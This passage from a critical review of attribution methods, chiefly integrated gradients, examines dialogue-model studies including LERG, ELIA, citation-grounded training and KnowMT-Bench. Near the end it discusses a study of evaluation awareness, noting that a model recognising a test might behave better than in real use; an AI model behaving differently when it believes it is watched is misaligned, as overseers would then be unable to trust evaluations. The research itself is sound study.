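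The gradient row could therefore refer to the plain gradient, gradient × input or IG. These methods can perform very differently. On a BERT classifier with planted words, the norm of the plain gradient found almost all of the planted words, while gradient × input found fewer than half. The row's results are therefore not good evidence for or against IG on dialogue.

### Guessing the reply from fragments

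For the study with human readers, Tuan and colleagues chose 200 conversations in which the history had at least ten tokens. Readers saw only the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest, and chose among four candidate replies. One was the real human reply, two came from other conversations, and one came from another turn of the same conversation. Three crowd workers answered each question for each method, which makes about 600 answers per method. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

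| Method | Correct choices | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.03% | 3.35 |
| Shapley value | 53.65% | 3.20 |
| LERG_L | 47.97% | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37% | 3.26 |
| Gradient | 42.52% | 2.97 |
| Random | 36.15% | 3.00 |
| Attention | 34.75% | 2.81 |

Guessing without any words would give 25%, so random tokens helped by 11 percentage points, and the gradient method added another 6. If the answers were independent, each percentage would have a standard error of about 2 points, and the gradient method's 6-point lead over random tokens would be just over two standard errors of the difference. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the answers come in groups of three about the same conversation.

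They describe LERG_S as significantly better than the Shapley value, but the difference in accuracy is only 2.4 points, less than one standard error by the same calculation. They report significance tests for the perplexity results but not for this comparison.

For example, a method that picks a fifth of the 15 words in "I have been waiting at the airport since six and now my flight is cancelled" might pick "airport", "flight" and "cancelled". The candidate replies are "Sorry about that", "Have you checked in yet?", "Two coffees, please" and "She starts school on Monday". "Airport" and "flight" reveal the topic, which rules out the last two. "Cancelled" then favours the apology over the question about checking in.

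A reader who always recognised the topic, but learned nothing else, could rule out the two replies from other conversations and guess between the other two, which would give the right answer about half the time. The best method reached 56%. Half is only a rough limit for such guessing, because real readers won't always recognise the topic and two unrelated conversations may share one. But much of the difference between methods could come from how often they show a word that reveals the topic. The workers also had little time to think, at an estimated six seconds or so per question.

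Readers would need the same kind of inference if the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model. A program that always showed the rarest words in the message would probably pick "airport" and "cancelled" too. The study has no such comparison, and random tokens are a weak substitute because many of them are words like "at" and "the". Readers would also do badly with a faithful attribution if the model had apologised mainly because of a word like "my". Readers never saw the complete message, so it is impossible to know how close 56% is to the best possible result.

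The perturbation methods had another advantage. LERG_S selects the words that make the human reply more likely, and that reply is the correct answer to the question, so the words point to the answer by design. This is reasonable for an explanation of that reply, but it means the task partly measures how well a method selects words that hint at a given text.

The reader study is still useful evidence that attributions can convey something about a reply to people who know nothing about the model. A study could test faithfulness by showing readers the attributions and asking them to predict the model's behaviour, for example whether it would still apologise if "cancelled" became "delayed", then checking their predictions against the model's actual reply. It would also need a control group that made the same predictions without seeing any attributions.

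### Readers and IG heat maps

A more recent user study included IG itself. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that explains the outputs of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. One of its three pages shows a heat map that the Inseq library computes with plain gradients, IG or occlusion. A second model, which can process images, describes the heat map in words. The other two pages analyse OLMo-2's internal activations.

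Eighteen computer science students used all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Beginners got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. These figures combine the questions from all three pages, and the attribution page itself offers three methods, so they don't show how well anyone understood an IG heat map.

Students rated the attribution page lower than the other two pages, and the heat map's ease of use had the lowest median rating in the study, 3 out of 5. In interviews, they said they found static pictures such as heat maps confusing and preferred ones they could explore.

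Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped close the gap between beginners and experts, because prior experience had no significant correlation with the scores. The study can't show this because no group used the application without the written explanations. Nearly everyone also answered nearly everything correctly, so experience could make little difference to the scores. The correlation was 0.30, and with 18 people it would have needed to be about 0.47 to be significant.

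The written explanations of IG heat maps had a reported "faithfulness" of 91.8%, compared with 86.8% for plain gradients and 88.0% for occlusion. This is the share of statements in the explanations that passed an automated check against the attribution scores. The check does not test whether those scores accurately describe the model.

Even that check can be too lenient. In one example, the written explanation was that the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and so ensured the correct answer, "Paris". The program marked this claim as verified because the average score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. The score supports the statement that "of" ranked high, but it is not evidence of how the model found the answer. A reader who saw the word "verified" next to the claim could easily believe all of it.

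### Citations in English and Hindi

Dialogue systems that cite their sources offer a natural test of attribution methods, because the citation indicates which part of the input the reply should depend on. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) trained six models to answer questions in English and Hindi from numbered passages and mark the passages they used. Three were encoder-decoder models from the Flan-T5 family, and the others were the decoder-only models LLaMA-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B.

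The paper's methods section describes IG with a baseline of zeros. The results section reports "gradient-based token saliency" at the input embeddings and doesn't mention a path or baseline, so it is unclear whether the numbers come from IG or plain gradients.

In either case, the paper reports only how widely the scores spread over the input. For the smallest Flan-T5 model, the entropy of the scores, a measure of this spread, rose from 4.36 before training to 4.50 after the last stage. The five highest-scoring tokens' share of the attribution fell from 37.8% to 32.6%. Pandya interprets this as a sign that well-trained models use more of the passage. But neither number depends on where the high scores are, and equal scores for every token would give the highest possible entropy. The paper doesn't report the obvious measure, which is the share of the attribution that falls on the cited passage.

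Pandya reports no gradient results for the decoder-only models and attributes their absence to differences in how gradients flow through causal attention. This is unlikely to be the reason, because training a decoder-only model requires gradients to flow through causal attention, and several of the deletion tests described earlier computed IG on Llama and Gemma models. A software problem seems more likely.

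A separate occlusion test removed the cited passage and counted how many of the citation markers disappeared from the reply:

| Model | Before training | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.647 | 0.889 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.656 | 0.909 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.960 | 0.808 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.696 | 0.632 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.767 | 0.000 |

Pandya concludes that decoder-only models, unlike encoder-decoder models, learn the format of citations without depending on the sources. Only Mistral clearly fits this description. According to a note to the table, Gemma produced no correct citations on these 100 examples after the later stages of training, so its zero may only mean that it had no markers to lose. LLaMA, also a decoder-only model, lost 63% of its markers.

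A high score is also ambiguous, because a marker for passage 1 may disappear only because the prompt no longer contains a passage with that number. Replacing the passage with different text under the same number would show whether its content mattered.

Attention and occlusion gave different results. In Flan-T5-Large, the average attention to the cited tokens fell from 0.030 to 0.022 during training, while the share of citations that depended on the passage rose from 66% to 91%. This is a reason to be careful about using attention as evidence of what a reply depends on. It is unclear whether the same caution applies to IG, because the study doesn't report attributions by passage. The study also had no human readers.

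### Long conversations

As a conversation gets longer, more of the dialogue history consists of the model's own earlier replies. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects answers to 801 questions about medicine, finance and law. Each model answered each question once without any earlier conversation and once at the end of a conversation of two to five questions, in which the model had written all the earlier answers. Most models answered less accurately in the conversation. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a score that combines the precision and completeness of the facts fell from 19.9% to 17.7%.

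These scores come from checking each answer against a reference answer, statement by statement, so they don't show which part of the history caused an error. The length of the conversation had only a slight effect on accuracy. To test whether errors in earlier answers caused later ones, Chen and colleagues changed the history. In 100 conversations about finance, they replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's earlier answers with answers that people had checked against evidence. The final answers were more accurate than in the ordinary conversations or when the model answered the question without any history. In another experiment, they took 85 questions that GPT-4o could answer well and changed only the previous turn. Correct but unrelated text harmed the answers least, unrelated errors harmed them more, and errors related to the question harmed them by far the most.

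This second experiment could easily become a test of IG on an open model. The experimenter knows which turn contains the error and can confirm its influence by correcting it. When the final answer repeats the error, a faithful attribution for the wrong words should give the altered turn a high score. The target score should cover only those words. If the error raises the log-probability of one wrong number by 4.0 in a 100-token answer, and affects nothing else, the average over the whole answer rises by only 0.04. The test would use real multi-turn conversations and answers of realistic length, and it wouldn't require anyone to judge which words look relevant.

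*Tokengeist* (2026) introduces a benchmark of conversations that could serve as another test. Each example marks part of an assistant's reply and the earlier turns that supplied its information. The benchmark has almost 4,000 marked passages, many from conversations in which the assistant uses software tools. The paper's method traces a reply to earlier turns and then traces those turns further back, which resembles the attribution graphs for reasoning described earlier.

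The paper tests this tracing with five methods for scoring a turn's influence. Three use attention or features derived from it, one compares the meaning of texts, and one removes text and measures the fall in log-probability. None is IG or GradientSHAP, although the design allows any scoring method. As with other relevance labels, the marked turns may not be ones the model used.

### Persona and safety

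Users usually can't see the persona text in a dialogue history, so it would be useful to know how much it affects a reply. In an additional experiment, the LERG researchers fine-tuned a GPT model on PersonaChat, whose speakers have short personal profiles. LERG_S again did better than the Shapley value. However, the researchers studied only the influence of the earlier turns, ignored the profiles, and tested no gradient-based method.

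A simple controlled test would be to add the line "I am afraid of flying" to a profile, find replies that change because of it, and check whether the line gets a high score for the words that changed.

IG has been used more in safety research, though not on ordinary replies. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses it to study whether models can tell a test from real use, which matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would. The study gave two Phi-3 chat models a text and forced them to answer either "Evaluation" or "Deployment". The target was a contrastive score, the difference between the logits of these two words.

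The calculation used 50 points on a straight path, but multiplied the average gradient by the input embedding instead of by the difference between input and baseline. The two are the same only if the baseline is zero. If a coordinate is 2.0 in the input and 0.5 in the baseline, with an average gradient of 1.0, IG gives it 1.5 and this formula gives 2.0.

The study also set the scores of its own instructions to zero, so only the tokens of the text received credit. If the instructions were blank in the baseline, this discards part of the total. For example, if the logit difference rises by 3.0 along the path and the instructions account for 1.2, the remaining scores add up to 1.8. Keeping the instructions unchanged in the baseline would avoid this.

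The results list tokens that push the models towards one label or the other. They explain how the models classify a text when asked to, which may differ from how the text affects their behaviour in other tasks. The steering experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is similarly limited as evidence about dialogue, because its attributions explained choices between given answers.

None of these studies is a controlled test of IG on dialogue replies, and none uses GradientSHAP. The method labelled "SHAP" in the LERG tables removes whole tokens and doesn't compute gradients, so it is not GradientSHAP.
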